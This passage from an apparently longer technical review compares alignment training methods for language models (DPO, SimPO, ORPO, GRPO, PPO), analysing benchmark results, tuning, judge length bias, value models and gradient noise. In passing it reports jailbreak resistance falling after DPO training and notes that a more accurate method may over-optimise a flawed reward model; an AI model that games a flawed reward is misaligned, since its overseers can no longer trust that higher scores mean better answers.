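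Xu and colleagues also repeated the SimPO paper's procedure of fine-tuning on chat data before preference training. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher log-probability. On Ministral, reference-free losses beat those with a reference policy by two to four points, while on the DeepSeek model all methods finished within 0.6 points of each other. Even on Ministral, SimPO scored only 51.2% and DPO 48.0%, and guessing would score 50%. Preference accuracy also favours SimPO, because DPO does not aim to rank answers by likelihood, and it is a poor guide to the quality of the answers a model would write.

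The paper's largest gap was on the same measure. On mathematics pairs sampled from the DeepSeek model itself, SimPO reached 72.4% and DPO 47.0%. In a related experiment, DPO's best accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference policy and 73% when the researchers replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. SimPO reached 75%. A frozen reference does seem to keep these likelihoods close to their starting values, as DPO's objective implies it should, but whether that is a fault depends on how good the reference policy was.

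### ORPO's failures on instruction-tuned models

ORPO's IFEval scores were 9 to 21 points below those of plain fine-tuning. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, found an even larger failure. They trained three small instruction-tuned models with six algorithms on versions of UltraFeedback, and GPT-5.4-mini rated the results on MT-Bench:

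| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

SimPO and DPO differ by at most 0.17 points on a benchmark known for failing to separate methods, so this gives no reason to prefer either. ORPO's drop on Llama is too large to dismiss in this way, and it affected every category of question, from mathematics to role-play.

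To look for traces of the damage inside the models, Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' internal activations. ORPO made the two kinds of answer harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen, and it weakened an internal feature they had chosen to track. But DPO also made the answers harder to distinguish without lowering the MT-Bench scores, while SimPO left them about as easy to distinguish as before. So this kind of change evidently doesn't predict how well a model answers.

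One possible cause is ORPO's imitation term, which can hurt a model that already writes better answers than the examples. Geng and colleagues tested imitation on a version of UltraFeedback restricted to answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Training the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas training it with DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5. A modern instruction-tuned model may have little to gain from imitating UltraFeedback's older answers. This would fit ORPO's better results in the SimPO paper, where the base models had more to learn and the instruction-tuned models were trained to imitate their own best samples.

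Imitation cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed under ORPO but lost only about four points on average when Geng and colleagues trained it by imitation. Plain fine-tuning did not ruin the models that Xu and colleagues trained either. An unsuitable learning rate is a plausible second cause, but nobody has tested it. The collapse is best read as a warning about using ORPO on a finished chat model with standard settings, and is weaker evidence about its original use on base models.

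### Unequal tuning

In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues tried up to 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. They say they tuned every baseline thoroughly and reported its best result.

Trying more settings tends to raise the best measured win rate even when all the settings are equally good. If every setting had the same true win rate and each measurement had a standard error of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would on average look 0.7 points better than the best of 12. That is too little to explain a lead of 6.4 points. But a wider search can also find settings that really are better, and DPO had less chance to benefit from this.

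The later tests had the opposite problem, because their searches for good SimPO settings were limited. *Tulu 3* reports only two attempts at SimPO. Geng and colleagues searched up to 32 combinations, but their highest learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-7}$, while Meng and colleagues had used $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for their Llama models. SimPO's win rate on the instruction-tuned Llama depended heavily on the learning rate, so the lower maximum may account for some of its deficit on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison is rough, because Geng and colleagues trained on more pairs, and the extra updates can partly make up for a lower learning rate.

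Xu and colleagues mostly used the default settings from each method's paper and list a single learning rate for training. Meng and colleagues had found that the best learning rate differs between methods and that the choice of rate greatly affects the scores. Repeating a run five times with an unsuitable setting gives a precise score for that setting but does not show how well the method performs when tuned. This is a particular problem for SimPO, which is sensitive to $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

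### Judge bias and answer length

Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Human labellers don't always agree with each other either. Purely random errors would only make real differences look smaller. If people preferred one model's answers on 60% of prompts, a judge that made random errors 35% of the time would prefer them on 53%. Systematic errors are worse, because they can favour one training method over another and don't average out with more prompts.

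Length is the best-documented of these biases. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, CPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 averaged 3,245 characters, compared with 1,808 for DPO's. CPO had the higher raw win rate, 28.8% to DPO's 24.9%, but correcting for length reversed the order, with DPO at 26.8% and CPO at 23.8%.

The length correction also decided a comparison between SimPO and DPO. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues retrained the instruction-tuned Llama on pairs chosen by a stronger reward model. SimPO and DPO both had an uncorrected win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter, so its corrected win rate was 53.7%, against 48.2% for DPO. This is a real advantage if the correction is accurate, but its size depends on a statistical model of how much the judge likes length.

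SimPO's answers are sometimes longer than DPO's. On the base version of Mistral, they were 26% longer, and correcting for length reduced SimPO's lead from 8.3 points to 6.4.

The source of the training labels can affect length too. Geng and colleagues relabelled their pairs with GPT-4o, which agreed with 80.5% of the original labels. Training with DPO on the new labels made answers about 200 characters longer and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, although the average over all benchmarks changed by only half a point. Geng and colleagues attribute the lower score to the benchmark's length correction. A difference of a few hundred characters can therefore change AlpacaEval 2 scores enough to be mistaken for a difference between algorithms.

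### Larger models, human raters and safety

None of these comparisons used a model with more than 9 billion parameters. *Tulu 3* reports training a 70-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, but only with length-averaged DPO. Larger models might narrow the gap between methods. When Meng and colleagues improved the starting model and the preference data, several losses had similar uncorrected win rates.

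No study had people compare answers from models trained with SimPO or ORPO against answers from models trained with DPO on the same data. Such a test would avoid the main weakness of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, their reliance on a language model as judge. It would also need several training runs per method, because scores can vary widely between runs. Only Xu and colleagues clearly report repeated runs, and in theirs ORPO's IFEval scores on Qwen had a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

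Safety is largely unmeasured in these comparisons. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly address it and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness. They did test truthfulness, where SimPO beat DPO by six points on the base version of Llama and lost by two on the base version of Mistral. Geng and colleagues ran six safety benchmarks on their DPO models. In the DPO model that matched Tülu 3's overall performance, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They trained a SimPO model on the same pairs but did not run the safety benchmarks on it.

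## Experiments comparing GRPO with PPO

Published comparisons of GRPO with PPO contradict one another. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that methods without a value model match or exceed PPO in practice and use far fewer computing resources. Yet *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that a repaired version of PPO beat DAPO, the company's own GRPO variant, by ten points. Such comparisons typically use a single batch size, meaning the number of sampled answers or task attempts in each policy update. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size and found that it often determines which method performs better.

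### The same comparison at many batch sizes

Wei and colleagues made more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Within each setting, both methods started from the same policy and maximised the same objective. This objective replaced the usual clipping with a simpler rule, which ignores any token whose probability has fallen below half, or risen above five times, its value at sampling. The language-model runs had no KL penalty. PPO sampled one answer to each prompt and GRPO usually sampled 16. The experiment therefore compares a value model with a group average, and is weaker evidence about the two algorithms as developers usually run them.

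For mathematics, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 problems with checkable answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For longer tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to carry out jobs on a computer by typing commands into a terminal. One attempt could take 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests on the final state of the machine set the reward. PPO used the length-dependent $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping. The table gives average scores in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks:

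| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
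| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat the most heavily bootstrapped PPO version by 2.0 and 1.2 points, and beat or tied the others. In terminal tasks, both PPO versions beat GRPO at 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 points, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

GRPO struggled with the smallest batch partly because it learns nothing from a problem when all the answers earn the same reward, whereas PPO can learn from a single answer. A batch of 4 held two answers to each of two problems. When answers are graded right or wrong, two answers to the same problem earn the same reward at least half the time, whatever the success rate. In at least a quarter of these batches, therefore, neither problem gave GRPO any signal.

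The mathematics scores are averages over three training runs, but each terminal-task score comes from a single run that the researchers evaluated eight times. Repeating the evaluation measures noise in the test, but not variation between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller terminal batch sizes, but those comparisons rely on only two GRPO runs, so two unusually poor runs could produce much the same pattern. At a batch size of 128, GRPO also trained on only eight different tasks per update, compared with 128 for PPO. Gradient measurements suggested that 16 answers per problem was close to the best group size for GRPO in mathematics, but the researchers did not check this for terminal tasks.

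Every run also had a fixed number of updates, 800 in mathematics and 200 in terminal tasks. Larger batches therefore used more sampled answers in total, with a batch size of 1,024 using 256 times as many as a batch size of 4. The experiments do not compare many small-batch updates with fewer large-batch updates using the same total number of answers. The policy's learning rate was $10^{-6}$ at every batch size, although the best rate may change with batch size.

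### Alignment and noise scale

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each method's update follows the direction of the true gradient $g$, which would raise the expected reward fastest. They consider only direction because optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's length. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the update and $g$, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

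Each method has an *alignment* $c$ and a *noise scale* $\nu$. The alignment is the cosine between $g$ and the method's average update, so it reflects bias. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate value model lowers it. Subtracting a group's mean reward shortens the average update without changing its direction, so GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1. The division reweights problems, which can lower the alignment. The noise scale is the variance of the update from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average update.

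Averaging over a batch of $B$ answers divides the variance by $B$ and leaves the bias alone. The expected cosine is then approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

At a batch size equal to $\nu$, the cosine is 71% of $c$. Larger batches bring it closer to $c$ but never above it.

A method with lower noise and lower alignment therefore does better in small batches and worse in large ones. Let $k = (c_{\text{GRPO}}/c_{\text{PPO}})^2$, which is above 1 when GRPO is the better aligned. Setting the two expected cosines equal and solving for $B$ gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

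$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}$$

To take made-up values, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. Then $k = 1/0.64 = 1.5625$ and

$$B^* = \frac{400 - 156.25}{0.5625} \approx 433$$

Now suppose lighter bootstrapping raises PPO's alignment to 0.95 at the cost of doubling its noise scale to 200. The crossover moves to about 1,650. The expected cosines are:

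| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 128 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The mathematics results follow the same pattern. The PPO version with $\alpha = 0.1$ fell behind as batches grew, while the versions with less bootstrapping kept up. If PPO has the same alignment as GRPO and less noise, their curves never cross, but with very large batches they get so close that the two methods are likely to perform about equally well after training.

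The formula also shows why longer tasks might favour PPO. Quadrupling every noise scale also quadruples the crossover, from 433 to about 1,730 in the example. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, each action adds its own noise to the update. Wei and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. The noise itself need not grow with the bound, so they measured it.

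### Measurements on simulated control tasks

The measurements come from two standard control problems with small neural networks, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. In Pendulum, the policy swings up a pole with one motor, and in HalfCheetah, it moves a simulated runner with six motors. The researchers estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 attempts and used the formula to predict the cosine in smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

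GRPO's noise scale rose with the length of the task. As attempts went from 5 to 25 to 200 actions, it rose from 144 to 1,949 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, and from 13 to 447 to 533 in Pendulum. In training, GRPO also needed larger batches to outperform PPO on longer tasks. Against heavily bootstrapped PPO in Pendulum, it led from a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, from 256 with 25, and only from 65,536 with 200. Wei and colleagues note that an earlier study of control tasks, *Learning without Critics?* by de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), also found PPO stronger over longer horizons.

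Some results fit the account less well. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, GRPO's update should have been better at every batch size, according to the formula. With 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at 65,536 attempts per update. At the noise scale measured there, GRPO's expected cosine would already be about 0.97, which leaves little room for a more accurate update to explain PPO's lead. However, noise grows sharply as a policy nears its best score, and the two methods may take different paths through training, which an analysis of one fixed policy cannot capture.

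The evidence for the explanation is indirect for language models. The researchers did not measure the alignments and noise scales behind those training results. The runs also used slightly outdated answers and AdamW, both of which weaken the link between the cosine and progress. The results in the first table hold even if the explanation is wrong.

### The cost in GPU-hours

PPO's value model takes extra computing time, so PPO and GRPO use different amounts of computing time at the same batch size. In terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a batch size of 128 scored 33.8%, while GRPO needed a batch size of 512 to reach 32.9%. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 hours on an H100 processor and the GRPO run took 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 hours of earlier value model training, which several PPO runs shared. Adding all of those hours to this run brings PPO to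 141 hours, still well under half of GRPO's figure. Both figures also leave out the ordinary processors that run the terminals. Their use grows with the number of attempts, so including it would widen PPO's lead.

In terminal tasks, GRPO matched both PPO versions at the largest batch size with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in terminal tasks, so a value model saves computation when it lets a developer generate fewer attempts. Once the batch is large enough for GRPO to match PPO, the value model only adds computation.

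The value models in these experiments also received information that the policy did not see and that many developers could not provide. This was the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, hiding this information from the value model changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points and the benchmark average by at most 0.3. The researchers did not repeat this test on terminal tasks, where PPO's advantage was largest.

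### DeepSeek's comparison and the choice of λ

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* contains one of the better-known comparisons in GRPO's favour. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on MATH with both algorithms. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open implementations, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$.

The default $\lambda = 0.95$ means extreme bootstrapping on long answers. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, it corresponds to $\alpha = 0.02$, a fifth of the lowest value that Wei and colleagues tried. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no bootstrapping, and the alignment account predicts a near-tie for a large batch. DeepSeek does not state the batch size for this test, so it is unclear whether PPO would have beaten GRPO with a smaller one.

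DeepSeek concluded that PPO could match GRPO, but only with extra tuning and a second large network. It also doubted that a value model could learn to predict the outcome of long reasoning at all, since a model that reflects may later overturn what it has written. Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs give this doubt some support. Even at the last token, a value model without the reference answer explained only 53% of the variation in rewards, against 97% for one that was given the answer. But training with either value model produced almost equally good policies, so a mediocre value model can still be useful.

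DeepSeek compared only two values of $\lambda$, and the best value may lie between them. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried $\lambda = 0.999888$, which keeps about 40% of the weight on the real outcome for the first token of an 8,192-token answer. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, this led to clearly higher training rewards than $\lambda = 1$ in runs with two seeds. They point out that earlier tests compared $\lambda = 1$ with much smaller values and so could have missed this narrow range. One of these was the test by Ahmadian and colleagues, in which reward rose steadily as $\lambda$ approached 1.

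### VAPO's repairs to the value model

ByteDance's researchers blamed PPO's failures on how developers train the value model. Developers often initialise it from the reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as an answer nears completion, which gives the tokens unwarranted positive advantages. To correct this, the researchers first train the value model for 50 steps on the final rewards of sampled answers, while keeping the policy fixed.

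Their second repair uses a separate $\lambda$ for each network. The value model uses $\lambda = 1$, so it learns from the real outcome instead of its own predictions. The policy can still use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The third repair, which Wei and colleagues later borrowed, is the rule that ties $\lambda$ to the answer's length.

*VAPO* combines these three with four changes that have nothing to do with the value model. ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and removed each change in turn:

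| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| without training the value model first | 11 |
| without separate values of λ | 33 |
| without fitting λ to the answer's length | 45 |
| without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| without imitating right answers | 54 |
| without sampling 16 answers per problem | 55 |
| PPO with none of the changes | 5 |

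DAPO scored 50 and DeepSeek's GRPO run scored 47 from the same base model. Removing any one of the three repairs drops PPO's score below both. The unrepaired PPO had stopped reasoning and was answering directly. GRPO would have beaten such a baseline by more than 40 points, almost entirely because the baseline's value model was badly trained.

The ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to interpret. Three VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it. But the DAPO and GRPO scores come from earlier reports, and VAPO includes an imitation term that DAPO lacks. Without this term, VAPO led by only four points on a test where each problem is worth 3.3. VAPO also samples 16 answers to each problem, as a GRPO run might. The ByteDance team found this slightly better than spreading the same number of answers over more problems.

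VAPO may have benefited from its batch size, which Wei and colleagues give as 512. They give 128 for SAO, another recent method with a value model. VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05 means very heavy bootstrapping, and Wei and colleagues' heavily bootstrapped PPO had lost its lead in mathematics by a batch size of 256. However, VAPO's answers were much longer, which should raise the batch size at which the lead disappears. The two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

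### Value models designed in 2026

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that VAPO's repairs were not always enough. They looked for remaining faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. Any sound training method should reach a nearly perfect score on these problems, so a failure points to the method.

Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. The cause was the clipping rule, and training became stable when they limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. They then lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99 to put more strain on the value model, and found that its predictions strayed outside the possible range of rewards. If the model predicts 1.4 when the highest reward is 1, even a right answer looks like a disappointment and gets an advantage of −0.4. Their remedy passes the network's raw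 output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

They also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the batch. When a policy answers nearly everything correctly, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and its updates should shrink with them. The division scales the small remaining errors back up, much as GRPO's division does when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

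The resulting method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), uses one answer per prompt. Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO, which used 16 answers per prompt, keeping the total number of answers the same. BPCO did better on competition mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two methods did about equally well with the base version of the larger model. Training the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using a value model with two of VAPO's repairs, but without BPCO's new ones, made no progress after the first 100 steps. The comparison shows that BPCO learns more from each answer, but not whether it uses less memory or computing time overall, because it doesn't count what the value model uses.

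Venkatraman and colleagues improved the value model's predictions by giving it information that the policy doesn't have. This need not bias the update, because a baseline may depend on anything that the next token cannot influence, such as the correct answer or the other answers in the group. It must not depend on the rest of the same answer or on that answer's reward.

They trained 4-billion-parameter models with batch sizes of 64 and 128, where Wei and colleagues' results suggest PPO should win. An ordinary value model beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. But it did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku, where the model fills in one square per turn. Bootstrapping cannot have biased the updates, since they used $\lambda = 1$, so noise is the more likely cause. The crossover formula assumes that a value model makes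 the update less noisy than a group average does, but a poor value model can make it noisier. The value models here were trained for only 20 steps before the policy began to change.

Giving the value model the completed grid produced the highest score of the three methods on Sudoku. On the program task, the value model instead received the group's other three answers and their rewards, and this method again scored higher than both alternatives. These scores are training rewards from two or three runs each, so they do not show whether the policies would also do better on new benchmarks.

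Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a compromise for developers who already run GRPO. Their method, TETHER, uses a weighted average of the two baselines:

$$b = (1 - \rho) \times \text{mean reward of the other answers} + \rho \times \text{value model's prediction}$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the algorithm moves it towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best. Suppose the other answers' rewards average 0.25, the value model predicts 0.6 partway through an answer, and $\rho$ has reached 0.4. The baseline is then 0.39, and if the answer is right, its next token gets an advantage of 0.61. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one, and still did worse on Sudoku.

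Other papers change how the value model learns. *EasyPPO* (2026) excludes overlong answers from the policy update but still trains the value model on them. It also rescales the value model's errors so that very noisy rewards do not dominate its training. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the value model on a classification problem instead of having it predict a single number.

### A tool-use task that favoured GRPO

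In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick the right software tool for a Spanish request but fill in its fields in English. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each algorithm, using the same reward, which gave partial credit for each field. The model trained with GRPO got 66.9% of calls completely right, and the one trained with PPO got 58.4%.

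The size of this gap is uncertain, although GRPO led in every comparison. Other tables in the same paper list 55.3% for the best GRPO checkpoint and 45.4% for the best PPO checkpoint. After a fixed amount of training, GRPO scored 51.5% and PPO 48.4% on one test, and 42.7% and 37.8% on another in which most of the tools were new. The percentages imply that the first test had about 235 requests, so the three-point gap there is about seven requests. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 67.4% at its best checkpoint, so a developer may not need either algorithm for this task.

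Chauhan and colleagues blame PPO's normalisation of advantages over the whole batch, which mixes easy and hard requests. When they tripled the reward on the tokens inside the fields, PPO's score fell from 45.4% to 25.9%, while GRPO's barely changed. Their explanation is consistent with Qi and colleagues' argument against batch normalisation, although that argument is based on different tasks. If their explanation is right, a developer could remove the normalisation and keep the value model. But batch normalisation does not always make PPO fail, because Wei and colleagues' PPO used it and still won in small batches.

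### Rewards that come from judges or people

None of these comparisons of GRPO with PPO used people's choices between answers as training data. In the closest test, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended prompts and had another language model score each answer against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up. Showing the rubric to the value model improved its predictions but not the policy. The nearest evidence on human preferences is Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that RLOO beat PPO, but their PPO predates all the repairs described here.

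The new designs would need some adapting for preference data. BPCO requires known minimum and maximum rewards, but the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no fixed limits. Most requests for advice or creative writing have no reference answer to give the value model, though it could still use the other answers in a group. Chat answers are also usually far shorter than terminal sessions, which by the noise-scale argument should lower the crossover and favour GRPO.

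Wei and colleagues measure an update's alignment against the gradient of whatever reward the developer supplies. An update with a cosine similarity of 1 can therefore still push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward is flawed, the more accurate method may start to over-optimise it in fewer steps.

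## Experiments comparing GRPO with DPO

Experiments comparing GRPO with DPO usually change the training data as well as the algorithm, because GRPO trains on answers sampled during training and DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. If GRPO does better, the cause may be its loss, the fresh answers, or a reward that carries more information than a label naming the better answer. Developers can separate these causes with *online DPO*, which samples new answers during training, ranks them with a reward model or a check, and applies DPO's loss to the resulting pairs.

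A fair comparison of GRPO and DPO would use the same starting model, prompts and source of feedback for both, and train each on answers from equally recent versions of its model. It would also give both methods similar compute budgets and equally thorough hyperparameter searches, and repeat each training run.

### The same prompts and rewards for both methods

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a paper from Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For general requests, an open reward model scored answers to 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used them to pair a random right answer with a random wrong one in mathematics, and the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring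 one for general requests.

The researchers also varied how often they copied the latest policy into the model that wrote the answers. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model throughout, while online DPO and GRPO always used the current policy. The first two columns below give accuracy on mathematics and the last two give scores from GPT-4 judges, all in percent:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
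|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers, as online DPO does, raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 30 points. Switching from online DPO to GRPO then lowered the win rate by 8 points but raised the Arena-Hard score by 4. In mathematics, fresh answers raised scores by three to five points, while the choice of loss made a difference of less than one point. So in this experiment, GRPO's lead over ordinary DPO came almost entirely from training on fresh answers.

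Lanchantin and colleagues used a version of GRPO that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so their result provides little evidence about how the original GRPO handles near-ties between reward-model scores. The reported errors also reflect noise in testing, not differences between training runs. DPO used only two answers from each group, but this does not seem to have hurt its performance, since pairing every right answer with every wrong one made no substantial difference in mathematics.

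Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and in mathematics the answers could become very short if the researchers kept the reference policy fixed. Updating the reference along with the policy reduced this risk.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports a clearer win for GRPO on prompts with constraints that a program can check. Both methods used the same prompts, checks and starting models. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. GRPO consistently scored higher on the IFEval and IFBench benchmarks. However, the DPO pairs were fixed, so this lead could have the same cause as the gap between offline and online DPO in Meta's experiment.

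### How close each method comes to the best possible reward

A method can earn a higher reward just by moving further from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., Apple, 2026) therefore compares GRPO, PPO and DPO with the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence.

The limit follows from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective, for which $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Averaging the left side over answers from $\pi^*$ gives one KL divergence, and averaging it over answers from the reference policy gives minus the other. Subtracting the two averages removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

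$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big)$$

We can compute this gain without training $\pi^*$ by sampling answers from the reference policy, weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, and subtracting the plain average reward from the weighted average. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, each good answer gets 7.4 times the weight of a bad one, so good answers make up 45% of the total weight. The gain is therefore 0.35, at a KL divergence of 0.41 from the reference policy, and no method can gain more at that divergence. Varying $\beta$ traces the full curve of maximum gain against KL divergence.

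The researchers estimated the curve from 10,000 samples per prompt on two tasks, safety and TL;DR summarisation. For safety, they used prompts from BeaverTails, a set designed to draw out harmful answers, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with a reward model fitted to a separate set of safety preferences. For summarisation, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a reward model fitted to human preferences. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs used to fit each reward model.

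They tried 13 settings each for GRPO and PPO on BeaverTails, 15 each on TL;DR, and 18 for DPO on both. The table shows the highest reward gain in any run at a KL divergence of at most 9.14 on BeaverTails and 7.96 on TL;DR. Best-of-N involves no training. It samples $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score.

| Method | BeaverTails gain | Share of the limit | TL;DR gain | Share of the limit |
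|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

All three trained methods also stayed well below the limit at smaller divergences. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every divergence, but at the largest it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the trained methods may fall short because they sample far fewer answers per prompt, but did not test this.

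The table compares peak rewards, which may occur at different KL divergences. To compare the methods across divergences, the researchers computed the area under each method's curve of reward against KL divergence, repeating PPO and GRPO with five seeds. PPO had the larger area with every seed, averaging 5.0 against GRPO's 4.1 on BeaverTails and 2.2 against 1.7 on TL;DR. So although GRPO's peaks were slightly higher, PPO got more reward for a given KL divergence.

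The TL;DR areas are hard to reconcile with the peaks. Over a KL range of 7.96, an area of 2.2 requires an average gain of about 0.27, which is more than PPO's best run in the search reached at any point. The repeated runs may have covered a wider KL range or used other settings. They did not include DPO, so it is unknown how much DPO's results would vary between seeds.

DPO's lower score is also hard to interpret because success was measured with the same reward model that GRPO and PPO had trained on. Where that model was wrong about the preference labels, its errors could raise GRPO's and PPO's scores and lower DPO's, since DPO trains directly on the labels. The experiment shows that GRPO was better at raising this score, but not that people would prefer its summaries or find its answers safer.

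Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a reward model error that preference labels cannot reveal. If labellers compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, adding any constant to the score of every refusal leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged. When a GRPO group contains both kinds of answer, their relative advantages depend on that arbitrary constant.

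### Harmful answers and needless refusals

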